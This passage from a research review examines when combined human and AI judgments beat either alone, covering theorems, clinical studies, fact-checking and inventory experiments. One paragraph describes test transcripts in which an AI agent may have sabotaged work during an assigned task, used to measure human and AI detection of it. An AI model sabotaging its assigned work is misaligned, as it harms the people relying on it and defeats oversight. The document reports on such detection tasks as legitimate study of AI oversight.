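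The theorem proves that a bad situation exists for every such rule, but not that bad situations are common. It does not apply if the members' predictions are known to be independent, or if the rule is learned from data on how their predictions and the outcomes are related. It also covers only yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse member. Choosing a member by coin flip is also safe in this sense, because its expected score is the average of the two members' scores, but that average can't beat the better member's score.

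### Accuracy gap and error correlation

If a rule does know how the members' predictions go together, how different can their abilities be before combining them stops being worthwhile? Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, answer this for tasks such as naming the object in a photograph. In their model, each member gives every possible label a score with normally distributed noise, and the true label tends to score higher. A member's strength, s, is the average lead of the true label divided by the size of the noise. With equally noisy members whose scores have correlation ρ, the best combination has strength:

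- √[(s_H² + s_A² − 2ρ s_H s_A) / (1 − ρ²)]

Accuracy rises with strength. When both members have strength s and their scores have correlation ρ, the formula for the combined strength reduces to s√(2 / (1 + ρ)). Combining two equally strong AIs therefore helps less the more correlated their scores are.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a human-AI pair that beats both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs, rather than one that beats its better member. They find that a pair meets this benchmark only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy gaps. The band depends on the correlations between members' scores, which on their image data were about 0.33 between human and AI, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two AIs. With these values, the formulas imply that a weaker human has to be at least 72% as strong as the AI, and a weaker AI at least 79% as strong as the human. A lower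 correlation between human and AI scores allows a larger gap, and if the scores were uncorrelated, 41% and 48% would be enough.

Against a single AI, the same formulas give a much more favorable result. The squared strength of the human-AI pair exceeds that of the AI alone by:

- (s_H − ρ s_A)² / (1 − ρ²)

This is never negative, and it is zero only when s_H equals ρ s_A exactly. In this model, an ideal combination passes the strong test with almost any human, though the gain may be tiny. The narrow band applies to a different question, whether to add a human or a second AI. The result also assumes that the rule uses the true value of every parameter and a detailed score for each label. People usually give one label and a rough confidence rating, which contain less information.

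Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for numerical estimates under the weak benchmark. If the decision-maker knows how the human's estimates, the AI's estimates and the truth are related, using any non-redundant AI information brings the squared error below that of the human alone. This result counts against any universal cutoff for error correlation.

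The correlation between the human's and the AI's errors is critical when the decision-maker doesn't know how good the AI is at the task. Byun and Wilder look for rules that are guaranteed not to hurt for any AI quality within some range. Such a rule exists if the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, a rule exists only if the AI is known to be good enough, and the human's estimates are noisy enough, to offset the correlation. On forecasting and social science data, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

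*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* nevertheless claims to have found a cutoff. Its claim is that, in a model with normally distributed signals, no confidence-based rule can beat the better member once the error correlation reaches a critical value. For two members with the same accuracy a, the printed formula for that value simplifies to:

- a² / (1 − a)

The formula gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy, passes 1 at about 62%, and reaches 3.2 at 80%. Correlations never exceed 1, so a bound of 3.2 rules nothing out. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance accuracy. Yet the paper's plain-English explanation says that two members with 80% accuracy need an error correlation below 0.8. The formula doesn't give that value, and 80% accuracy isn't near chance.

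The impossibility claim is doubtful even when the members' accuracy is near chance. If two members are each right 55% of the time and their signals are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, their errors have a correlation of about 0.71, above the formula's cutoff of 0.67. Following the more confident member still raises accuracy from 55.0% to 55.1%. This gain is too small to be useful, but the claim is that no gain is possible. Gains do end when a rule's share of right picks falls to the disagreement threshold, as in the last step of the proof sketch, but that step does not show that error correlation alone determines when this happens.

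The paper's data support a weaker conclusion, that low error correlation suggests combining will help, but high correlation does not prove it is pointless. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs from the image data of Steyvers and colleagues, those with error correlation below the estimated cutoff gained 4.2% on average from being combined. Those above it gained 0.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

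### Correcting each other's errors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, avoid assumptions about signals or confidence altogether. They classify each case by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right, and define two conditions:

- Human correction: when the final decision follows the human against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
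- Algorithmic correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the human, it is right more often than wrong.

If the team always keeps an answer that both members gave, it passes the strong test exactly when both conditions hold. Human correction alone is enough when the AI is the better member, and algorithmic correction alone is enough when the human is better. This restates the disagreement threshold in terms of switches. Campagner and colleagues also give a version for teams that sometimes reject a shared answer, which adds the shared errors the team fixes and subtracts the shared correct answers it rejects.

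These conditions are exact because they are a way of accounting for T − A and T − H. For the same reason, no one can use them to explain or predict a team's success without measuring them on one set of cases and testing them on another.

Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts also show how many disagreements each team needed to resolve correctly, and how many it did:

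| Study | Clinician's first answer | AI | Final decision | Right picks needed | Right picks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Endoscopy, colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |
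| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |

The final decisions beat the clinicians' first answers in all seven studies, so every team passes the weak test, though the MRI team passes by only one point. Only the last three teams pass the strong test. In those three studies the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, so the two tests are the same.

In the other four studies, human correction failed because clinicians overruled the AI too often, and they would have done better by deferring to it more. Clinicians who were right at first and then saw a wrong AI answer gave up their own answer only 9% to 15% of the time, while those who were wrong and saw a right AI answer rejected it 59% to 84% of the time. The radiologists reading knee MRIs kept their first answer in 87% of disagreements. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which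 a strong AI erodes the human's habit of correcting it, but the counts don't support that explanation.

Some of the gains also came from cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. On colitis activity, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the first ones, out of 4,336. Choosing between the clinician's answer and the AI's when they differed accounts for 33 of these. The other 37 are the net result of clinicians changing answers that the AI had confirmed. A second look at the case might have produced some of these changes without any AI. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies (all but spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions), so the results are better evidence of how clinicians treat advice than of what medical AI can do.

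Clinicians in these studies act as the combination rule themselves, and they can combine two answers badly in more than one way. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count any shared evidence twice. With little overlap, such a person gains from the AI's help until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and only a stronger one helps. With a lot of overlap, the AI becomes good enough to replace the person before it is good enough to help, so the team fails the strong test at every level of AI ability.

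### What the theorems leave to measurement

The theorems show that strong complementarity is possible with correlated errors and unequal members, provided that something available before the decision indicates who is right. They don't establish whether a particular task offers such a signal, and the fracture example shows that each member's accuracy and calibration don't establish it either. Finding out requires collecting both members' answers to the same cases, along with the correct answers, then choosing a combination rule on some of those cases and testing it on the rest.

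Showing that a combination rule beats both members can take a lot of data. Suppose a rule overrides a more accurate AI on 5% of cases, always ones where exactly one member is right, and 55% of the overrides are correct. The rule is then half a percentage point more accurate than the AI alone. Researchers would need nearly 400 overrides, or almost 8,000 cases with known answers, to distinguish 55% from 50% with a 95% confidence interval. They would also have to repeat the measurement when the AI changes, because a new model may err on different cases even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

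## Studies that combine independent human and AI answers

To test a combination rule, researchers can have people and an AI answer the same questions separately, store the answers, and apply the rule afterwards. They can use the same answers to calculate the headroom and capture rate of any number of rules, including rules devised later. Researchers can't use this design to learn what people do when they see the AI's answer, because participants never see it. They also can't learn whether people would try as hard if they knew that a rule might discard their answer.

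### Varied questions and a wide accuracy gap

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing sets. Some asked for facts that take a web search to find. Others were about long stories, graduate-level science or logic puzzles, and three sets asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a transcript. The 420 raters came from Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, and had experience evaluating AI but no special knowledge of the subjects. Three to five raters answered each question and said how confident they were. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was used as the AI's answer. The raters could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of their answers may not have been fully independent.

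Leaving out the set that was too easy for the AI, Xu and colleagues fitted their rules on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952:

| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 81% |
| AI only | 266 | 27.9% | 77% |
| Human majority only | 85 | 8.9% | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 52% |

The human majority scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the oracle 77.8%. The best rule used the human answer when human confidence was above one threshold and AI confidence was below another. It scored 69.3%, with four more correct answers than the AI alone and a capture rate of 4.7%. It sent just 9 of the 85 questions that only the humans got right to humans. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

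The last column of the table helps explain the low capture rate. The AI was least confident on questions that neither it nor the humans got right, so a rule that hands people the AI's low-confidence questions mostly gives them ones they can't answer either. On the 76 questions that only the humans got right but that stayed with the AI, its average confidence was 70%.

The gain of four questions, three from web search and one from science, is weak evidence. In the science set, the correct answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% in the other multiple-choice sets. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the result is compatible with no gain.

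They see more promise in the transcripts of AI behavior, which made up 19% of the test questions but 33% (28 of 85) of those that only humans got right. The headroom was largest, at 21.9 points, for transcripts in which an AI agent may have sabotaged something while doing its assigned work. But on these yes-or-no questions, the human majority was right only about 42% of the time and the AI about 58%. Pairing the AI with a coin flip would have produced 21.1 points of headroom on average, so the 21.9 points are not evidence that the humans knew something the AI didn't. The answer key was also questionable, because it counted a transcript as innocent if the agent completed its main task but not the sabotage, even though the agent might have tried to sabotage and failed.

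### Safety tasks with a narrow gap

Shi and colleagues collected answers from 416 raters to 3,957 questions in summer 2026. All the tasks resemble work people do when they check AI systems. Raters judged whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, and whether statements about different cultures were true. They also answered reasoning puzzles, web-search questions and questions about bias. The human answer was the most common one among three raters, and the AI answer was the most common of five from the same model.

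Humans scored 62.5%, the AI (Claude Sonnet 4.6) 65.3% and the oracle 78.0%. The accuracy gap between humans and the AI was about 3 points, compared with 19 in the study by Xu and colleagues, and the headroom was larger. The oracle was also higher when a model was paired with humans than when it was paired with a second model. On seven of the eight datasets, humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

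The rules achieved little of this potential improvement. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, each with a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling that measure, and a human-AI pairing. For each, they used the rule that did best on the test questions, which favors the rules. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

Their pooled results look better. One simple rule follows either the humans or the AI, depending on whose answers agree more with one another. On the 3,163 test questions, this rule scored 67.9% with Sonnet, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for the humans. With Gemini, it scored 65.7%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone. Both gains over the AI alone were statistically significant, and each was about 7% of the headroom.

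The two results differ mainly because they use different reference points. The average over configurations compares each rule with the better source on that dataset, while the pooled figures use the better source overall. On the cultural questions, for example, adding humans raised Gemini's score from 67.0% to 70.0%, but the humans alone scored 71.0%. Using only the better source's answers on each dataset would have scored about 67.1% with Gemini and 68.1% with Sonnet, beating the rule in both cases. This calculation is somewhat generous because it uses the test results to identify the better source, but it suggests that knowing which tasks people are good at helped at least as much as knowing which individual answers to trust.

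Adding unaided humans' answers produced its largest gain on web-search questions, where another rule raised Sonnet's score from 81.2% to 86.2%, half of the available headroom. Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, so switching from Sonnet to Gemini would have helped more than adding three people.

Each cultural question listed several statements to mark as true or false, and the number Sonnet marked as true could be another signal, besides confidence, of whether to use its answer or the humans'. Among questions that only one side got entirely right, the humans were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and the humans 20. Using the humans' answers only when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have added about 6 points to Sonnet's score on this dataset. But exactly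 one statement was true in 93% of the questions, so telling the model this might have fixed many of the same errors without any human help.

Shi and colleagues found that human strengths identified in one set of tasks were a poor guide to when to use human answers in another. They gave another model, GPT-5.4-mini, written descriptions of the kinds of question on which people had outperformed the AI in the study by Xu and colleagues. The model then decided from each new question alone whether to use the human or the AI answer. Its choices scored about 1 point below the AI alone on average, which was not a significant difference, and 7 points below it on the cultural questions.

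### One person or a committee

In most of these figures, the score for "the human alone" is a committee's. In the study by Xu and colleagues, individual raters scored 43.5% and majority votes scored 49.9%, so their best rule beats the human alone by 26 points if the human is one person and by 19 if it is a committee. The choice between the two affects the weak benchmark most. It affects the strong benchmark only if the committee scores higher than the AI, or if the rule works better with a committee's answers.

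Voting doesn't help equally on every task, as the unaided raters in the study by Shi and colleagues show:

| Task | One rater | Three raters voting | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 60.2% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Web-search questions | 71.2% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| Instructions to a robot | 82.9% | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Preferred chatbot reply | 47.0% | 46.1% | 53.4% |

On a two-option question, three people who are each right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, produce a correct majority with probability:

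- p²(3 − 2p)

The formula's result is higher than p when p is above one half and lower than p when p is below one half. For the chatbot replies, where individuals did slightly worse than chance, the formula gives 45.5%, close to the committees' score of 46.1%.

People's errors are usually correlated, which makes committees less accurate than the formula predicts. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Committees would have been right 75.6% of the time if errors had been independent. They were actually right 70.5% of the time, so they achieved about a third of that improvement.

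A difference in committee size can also look like an effect of AI. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per web-search question from unaided raters, left over from earlier data collection, and about three from raters with AI assistance. The larger committees voted more accurately, which reversed the apparent effect of the assistance, so the researchers removed the older answers before calculating their results.

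### Combinations that gained more

The clearest recent success is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind. Human raters and an AI rater judged whether 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers to users were accurate. Individual humans scored 75.1% and majority votes 80.6%. The AI rater, which could search the web, scored 87.7%. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed.

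The rule accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human majority. It scored 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The gain came from 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. Humans judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. These were 15% of all the sentences, so the 10.8-point advantage added 1.6 points overall.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates the gain a little. The result is more convincing because every threshold in a range below 74% also beat the AI alone, and because the same threshold produced 90.3% when they collected new ratings from a more experienced pool. But the new ratings were for the same sentences and AI verdicts, so they don't show that the threshold would work on other material.

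A version with AI assistance scored 91.3%. For the doubtful sentences, raters saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict, so their answers were no longer independent of the AI. Some of the raters had also taken part in earlier rounds, and practice may explain part of the improvement, because individual raters without assistance later improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, seeing the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference.

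An older success comes from ImageNet-16H, the image dataset of Steyvers and colleagues (2022). People and image-recognition networks separately sorted photographs into 16 categories, and the researchers added visual noise so that both would make mistakes. A person combined with a network could outperform two people or two networks, provided the accuracy gap stayed within the limits described earlier. Conditions were favorable because the networks gave a score for every category and their scores were less correlated with people's than with each other's. Those networks had learned only from images, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be with current general-purpose models.

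Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to medicine in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made independently after reading descriptions of patients. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Open-ended diagnosis suits this method because there are many possible wrong answers. If a physician and a model independently name the same rare disease, they are probably right, whereas two members guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time.

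### Why some combinations gain more than others

Error correlation and the accuracy gap don't fully explain the differences among the three studies of language models:

| Study | Human majority | AI | Combination | Gain over AI | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 0.4 points | 0.28 |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 0.9 points | 0.41 |
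| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 1.6 points | not reported |

The 0.28 follows from the counts that Xu and colleagues report. Human and AI errors were less correlated in their study than in the other study with a known figure, yet the combination gained less, probably because the humans were so much less accurate than the AI. The accuracy gap can't be the whole explanation either, since it was 7 points in the fact-checking study and only 2 in the study by Shi and colleagues.

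In the fact-checking study, humans outscored the AI by 71.3% to 60.5% on the 15% of questions where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues also examined a low-confidence group, about 13% of their test questions, on which the human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. In both studies, low confidence was a sign that the AI might be wrong, but only in the fact-checking study was it also a sign that people would do better.

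The usual measures of a confidence signal don't capture this distinction. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best signal that Xu and colleagues tested predicted the AI's errors quite well but gave little help in choosing between the AI and the humans. Its AUROC was 0.81 across their whole benchmark, higher than the 0.73 that Shi and colleagues report for Sonnet's stated confidence. On the transcripts of suspicious behavior, every signal had an AUROC close to 0.5.

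The number of possible answers may be part of the reason. An AI that is unsure about a yes-or-no question will still be right about half the time or more, and a person with moderate skill can beat that. An open-ended science question that leaves an AI unsure is often too hard for most people as well. Results from the study by Shi and colleagues suggest that subject matter is also important. When at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, humans won more of the disagreements on cultural questions (33 to 17), but Sonnet won more on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

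A separate problem is that Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times when a robot's instructions were unsafe. The agreement-based rule resolved ties in favor of the AI, so it rejected 39 correct human answers on these tasks, even where the humans were unanimous. Collecting more answers from the same model won't help if it keeps making the same mistake.

Shi and colleagues also tried to predict errors from a model's internal activity, using Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals they could read. One predictor learned directly from examples where the human or the AI had been right. It chose the humans' answer for 96% of questions and beat both the humans and the AI on only two of the eight datasets. It was trained on only 794 questions, so a larger training set might improve it. None of the methods consistently beat both the humans and the AI.

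### Answers collected after people have seen the AI's

The same studies give some idea of what happens when the answers are no longer independent. Shi and colleagues had other raters answer with one of two kinds of AI help. Some saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Others saw the task divided into smaller questions, most of which Gemini had already answered. Overall accuracy changed slightly, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5%.

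Those averages don't show that people corrected far fewer AI errors when they had AI help. On questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's candidates. On questions Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions. With Sonnet's candidates, the share of all questions that only the human got right falls from 12.7% to about 7%, so any rule for combining answers has less to gain. People did better with help when the model was right, but a rule gains nothing from that if it would have used the model's answer anyway. The study's records don't show whether raters were randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

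Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. On low-confidence questions, seeing the AI's two likeliest answers raised individual accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and by a non-significant 5 points when it was wrong. In *Tool and Trainer?*, AI help during the task made people's remaining errors more varied and increased the benefit of voting. But that result concerns only the overlap among people's errors. AI help could reduce that overlap while making people's errors overlap more with the AI's.

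*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares combining independent human and AI answers with giving people the AI's advice. To combine answers, a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This amounts to a majority vote of two people and one AI. The study simulated this procedure with stored answers from ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and hotel reviews, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases.

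The vote was more accurate than people advised by the AI in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall but by as little as 0.2 points. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so part of the advantage comes from extra human work. The rest comes from how people treat advice. When the AI was right and a person had first disagreed with it, the advised person switched 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the vote sided with the AI 71% of the time. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's error 47% of the time.

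Beating advised people isn't the same as beating the AI. If all three answers are independent, and each person is right with probability h, the vote beats the AI only when:

- A < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

People who are right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right up to about 84% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, so they could improve only on an AI that was right less than 52% of the time. The AI was right 87% of the time, so the vote had no realistic chance of passing the test for strong complementarity.

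Across all ten datasets, the vote was on average about as accurate as the AI alone, according to a rough calculation from the averages Berger and colleagues report for disagreements. The AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The second person rejected the AI's correct answer in 29% of the first group, which lowered the vote's accuracy by about 6 points relative to the AI alone, and corrected the AI's error in 47% of the second group, which raised it by about 6 points.

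## Experiments in which people work with the AI

To learn how people use an AI's answers, researchers run experiments with three arms: people alone, people with the AI, and the AI alone.

Ideally, researchers randomly assign people to work alone or with the AI. Another design needs fewer participants because it compares people with themselves, which removes chance differences between groups. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again, and the first answers supply the human-alone score. But people who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which makes the test for weak complementarity easier to pass. Some answers might also improve on a second look without any AI.

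### How to test each benchmark

The weak benchmark requires a statistical test of whether the team beats the human alone by more than chance would explain. The strong benchmark adds the same test against the AI alone, and the team has to pass both.

The tests comparing the team with the human alone and with the AI alone can each use the usual 5% threshold, with no correction for running two tests. If a team does not have strong complementarity, it is no better than at least one of its members. The test against that member will give a false positive at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other test to show a gain as well cannot make false positives more common. However, requiring both also means that researchers miss more real gains. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the chance that both do so can be as low as 60%.

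A tempting shortcut is to take the higher of the two measured averages as the baseline and test only against that. Suppose the human and the AI are both right 70% of the time, and each measured average has a standard error of 2 points (its typical distance from the true value). Sometimes the human's average will come out higher and sometimes the AI's, but the shortcut always picks the higher one. The baseline will therefore be 71.1% on average, although neither member is that good. When the members are equally good and their averages have independent standard errors of s, the baseline is too high by:

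- s / √π ≈ 0.56s

A team that is truly one point better than both members would, on average, look slightly worse than this baseline. The bias is largest when the members are evenly matched, which many experiments arrange on purpose. It almost disappears when one member is clearly better, falling to 0.04 points at a true gap of 5 points. Testing the team against each member separately avoids the problem because neither baseline depends on which average happened to come out higher.

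The same effect can also inflate the team's score. If researchers try five equally good versions of a team, each measured with a standard error of 2 points, the best of the five will look 2.3 points better than it is, on average.

Researchers often treat the AI's score as exact, because the AI scores the same every time on a fixed set of cases. This is reasonable for claims about those cases, but claims about the task in general also have to account for how the score might differ on other cases. Experiments with a hundred participants often use only 15 or 20 cases.

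### Averages that hide who gains

A team can pass both tests even if none of its members, working with the AI, beats both their own unaided score and the AI's. In the earlier example, half the people score 90%, half score 60% and the AI scores 75%. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the team averages 82.5% and passes the strong test by 7.5 points. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* calls this a selection effect.

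*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked people to judge whether blood in a vessel was flowing or stalled, with advice from simulated AIs. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy. Highly skilled participants generally knew when to follow the advice, and their accuracy typically held steady or improved. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, some of whom got worse. A study of novices alone would have found weak complementarity but not strong, while a study of skilled people alone might have found both.

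### Matching the AI to the people

Bansal and colleagues designed their 2021 experiments to give teams a good chance of passing the strong test. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law school admission questions, with about 100 participants in each condition. They chose questions on which the AI would be about as accurate as people. The AI's accuracy was 84% on both kinds of review and 65% on the law questions.

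On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. The spread of participants' scores implies that the team's gains over people alone and over the AI alone are both far larger than chance would produce, so the team passes both tests. Teams also scored higher than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. Compared with unaided people, their scores were 20.1% higher in relative terms on the law questions, but only 2.2% higher, or about two percentage points, on the book reviews.

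There were only 50 beer reviews, and the whole gain over the AI came from the 8 it got wrong. In a different 50, the AI's errors might have been harder to spot. Participants also learned the right answer after every review, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

Hemmer and colleagues tested two possible sources of complementarity. In both experiments, participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. All of them saw the address, size and number of rooms, the same information the AI had. A randomly chosen group also saw a photograph of each house.

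| Average error | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photographs (53 people) | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With photographs (48 people) | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Both teams easily pass the weak test. The results establish strong complementarity only for the team with photographs, whose error was $15,071 lower than the AI's. Without photographs, the team's error was $2,985 lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teams' capture rates were 7% of the headroom without photographs and 24% with them.

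The photographs gave people information that the researchers had withheld from the AI. The result shows that people can use such an advantage, but it doesn't show how often they have one. People would lose this particular advantage if they worked with a model that can read images.

In the second experiment, 144 people named the objects in 15 distorted photographs. One group worked with an ordinary image-recognition model, and the other with a model trained to do well on images that people find difficult. Each model was right on 11 of the 15 images (73.3%), and unaided people averaged about 70%. Teams using the ordinary model scored 75.3%, and teams using the specially trained model scored 85.4%. Both kinds of team scored significantly higher than the AI alone, so both meet the benchmark for strong complementarity.

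Headroom was 24.8 points with the specially trained model and 6.4 with the ordinary one, and the team achieved a larger share of it with the specially trained model (49% compared with 30%). But the two models were equally accurate in the experiment because of how the images were chosen. On the full set of test images, the specially trained model was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. A company choosing between them would have to weigh the better fit with people against a loss of about 7 points in accuracy when the AI works alone, and the experiment leaves out that loss.

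An experiment with a real work task had a similar outcome. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people annotated videos alone or with one of two AIs. The measure was F1, which rewards marking everything that should be marked and nothing else. People alone scored 94.5%, while the two teams scored 96.9% and 96.8% and were also faster. Both AIs did worse alone than people did, so the teams meet both the weak and strong benchmarks.

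### Equal accuracy, different confidence

An AI's accuracy does not determine how useful its advice is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) showed 110 people short animations of colored dots and asked which of four colors was most common. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds. They learned the right answer at the end of each of the 100 trials.

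Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of five AIs. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC). The fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

| Confidence AUROC | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus better member |
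|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% | +1 point |
| 0.76 | 55% | 66% | 69% | +3 points |
| 0.89 | 53% | 66% | 73% | +7 points |
| 0.99 | 53% | 66% | 78% | +12 points |
| 0.99 | 57% | 55% | 78% | +21 points |

All five teams show weak complementarity. With only 21 to 23 people per group, the first two gains over the AI could be due to chance, so strong complementarity is clear only at an AUROC of 0.89 or more. Li and Steyvers also counted how many people did better than both their own first answers and the AI, and found that this became more likely as the AI's confidence became more informative.

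The least accurate AI produced a team as good as any other, because a person who knows when the AI is wrong can answer those questions unaided. If people are as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others, an ideal user, who follows the AI only when it is right, would score 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53 = 84% with the 66% accurate AI and 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 = 81% with the 55% accurate one. Lowering the AI's accuracy by 11 points would lower the ideal user's score by only about 3 points, and real users came fairly close to the ideal scores.

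Confidence is rarely this informative in practice. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC for Sonnet was 0.73, closest to the second row, where the gain over the AI was 3 points (95% interval from about −1 to 7, calculated from the spread of scores).

### Ordering stock with a language model

The 2026 experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* is a stronger test in some ways, because participants used a real language model and made a series of connected decisions. In a classroom, 69 volunteers managed the stock of a clothing product. In each period they saw recent demand and deliveries and decided how much to order. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Their score was their profit as a share of what they could have earned by serving every customer with no stock left over.

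Participants played up to three games, each with a different product and a different way of working, in a random combination. The results were:

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with advice from the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

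The second row serves as the human alone, the third as the AI alone and the fourth as the team. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the team separately against the human and the AI. The team beat both the people without the language model (p = 0.00025) and the language model without people (p = 0.000009). To measure the gain, they took the better of the human and AI results in each game and averaged them, which gives the baseline of 0.484.

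The human-only arm already had the algorithm's advice, so the weak test was probably harder to pass than a comparison with unaided people would have been. The weak test is the right comparison for a company that already uses such an algorithm and is considering adding a language model. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm itself helps people, since nobody played without it.

The last row shows that the team's success doesn't extend to every way of combining the same people, algorithm and language model. In this arrangement, the language model placed the orders and people could only offer written guidance every four periods. It scored no better than the people or the language model alone. The researchers note that better ways of passing on guidance might change this.

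They then asked how many individuals had gained. Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so they could not calculate any one person's gain. They could still compare the scores of the two groups. For each person who played without the language model, they took the better of that person's score and the AI's. The average team score minus the average of these figures estimates the average individual gain:

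| Game | Average individual gain | 95% interval | Share who gained, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 | 60.5% |
| 2 | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 | 35.9% |

The three gains average 0.019, well below the gain of 0.050 over the population baseline. The group could have gained the remaining 0.03 if everyone had relied on whichever was better at that game, themselves or the AI, without improving on either. This stricter baseline is probably too high, because nobody could have known in advance which was better and a person's score in one game is partly luck. Even so, individuals showed a clear average gain in only one of the three games.

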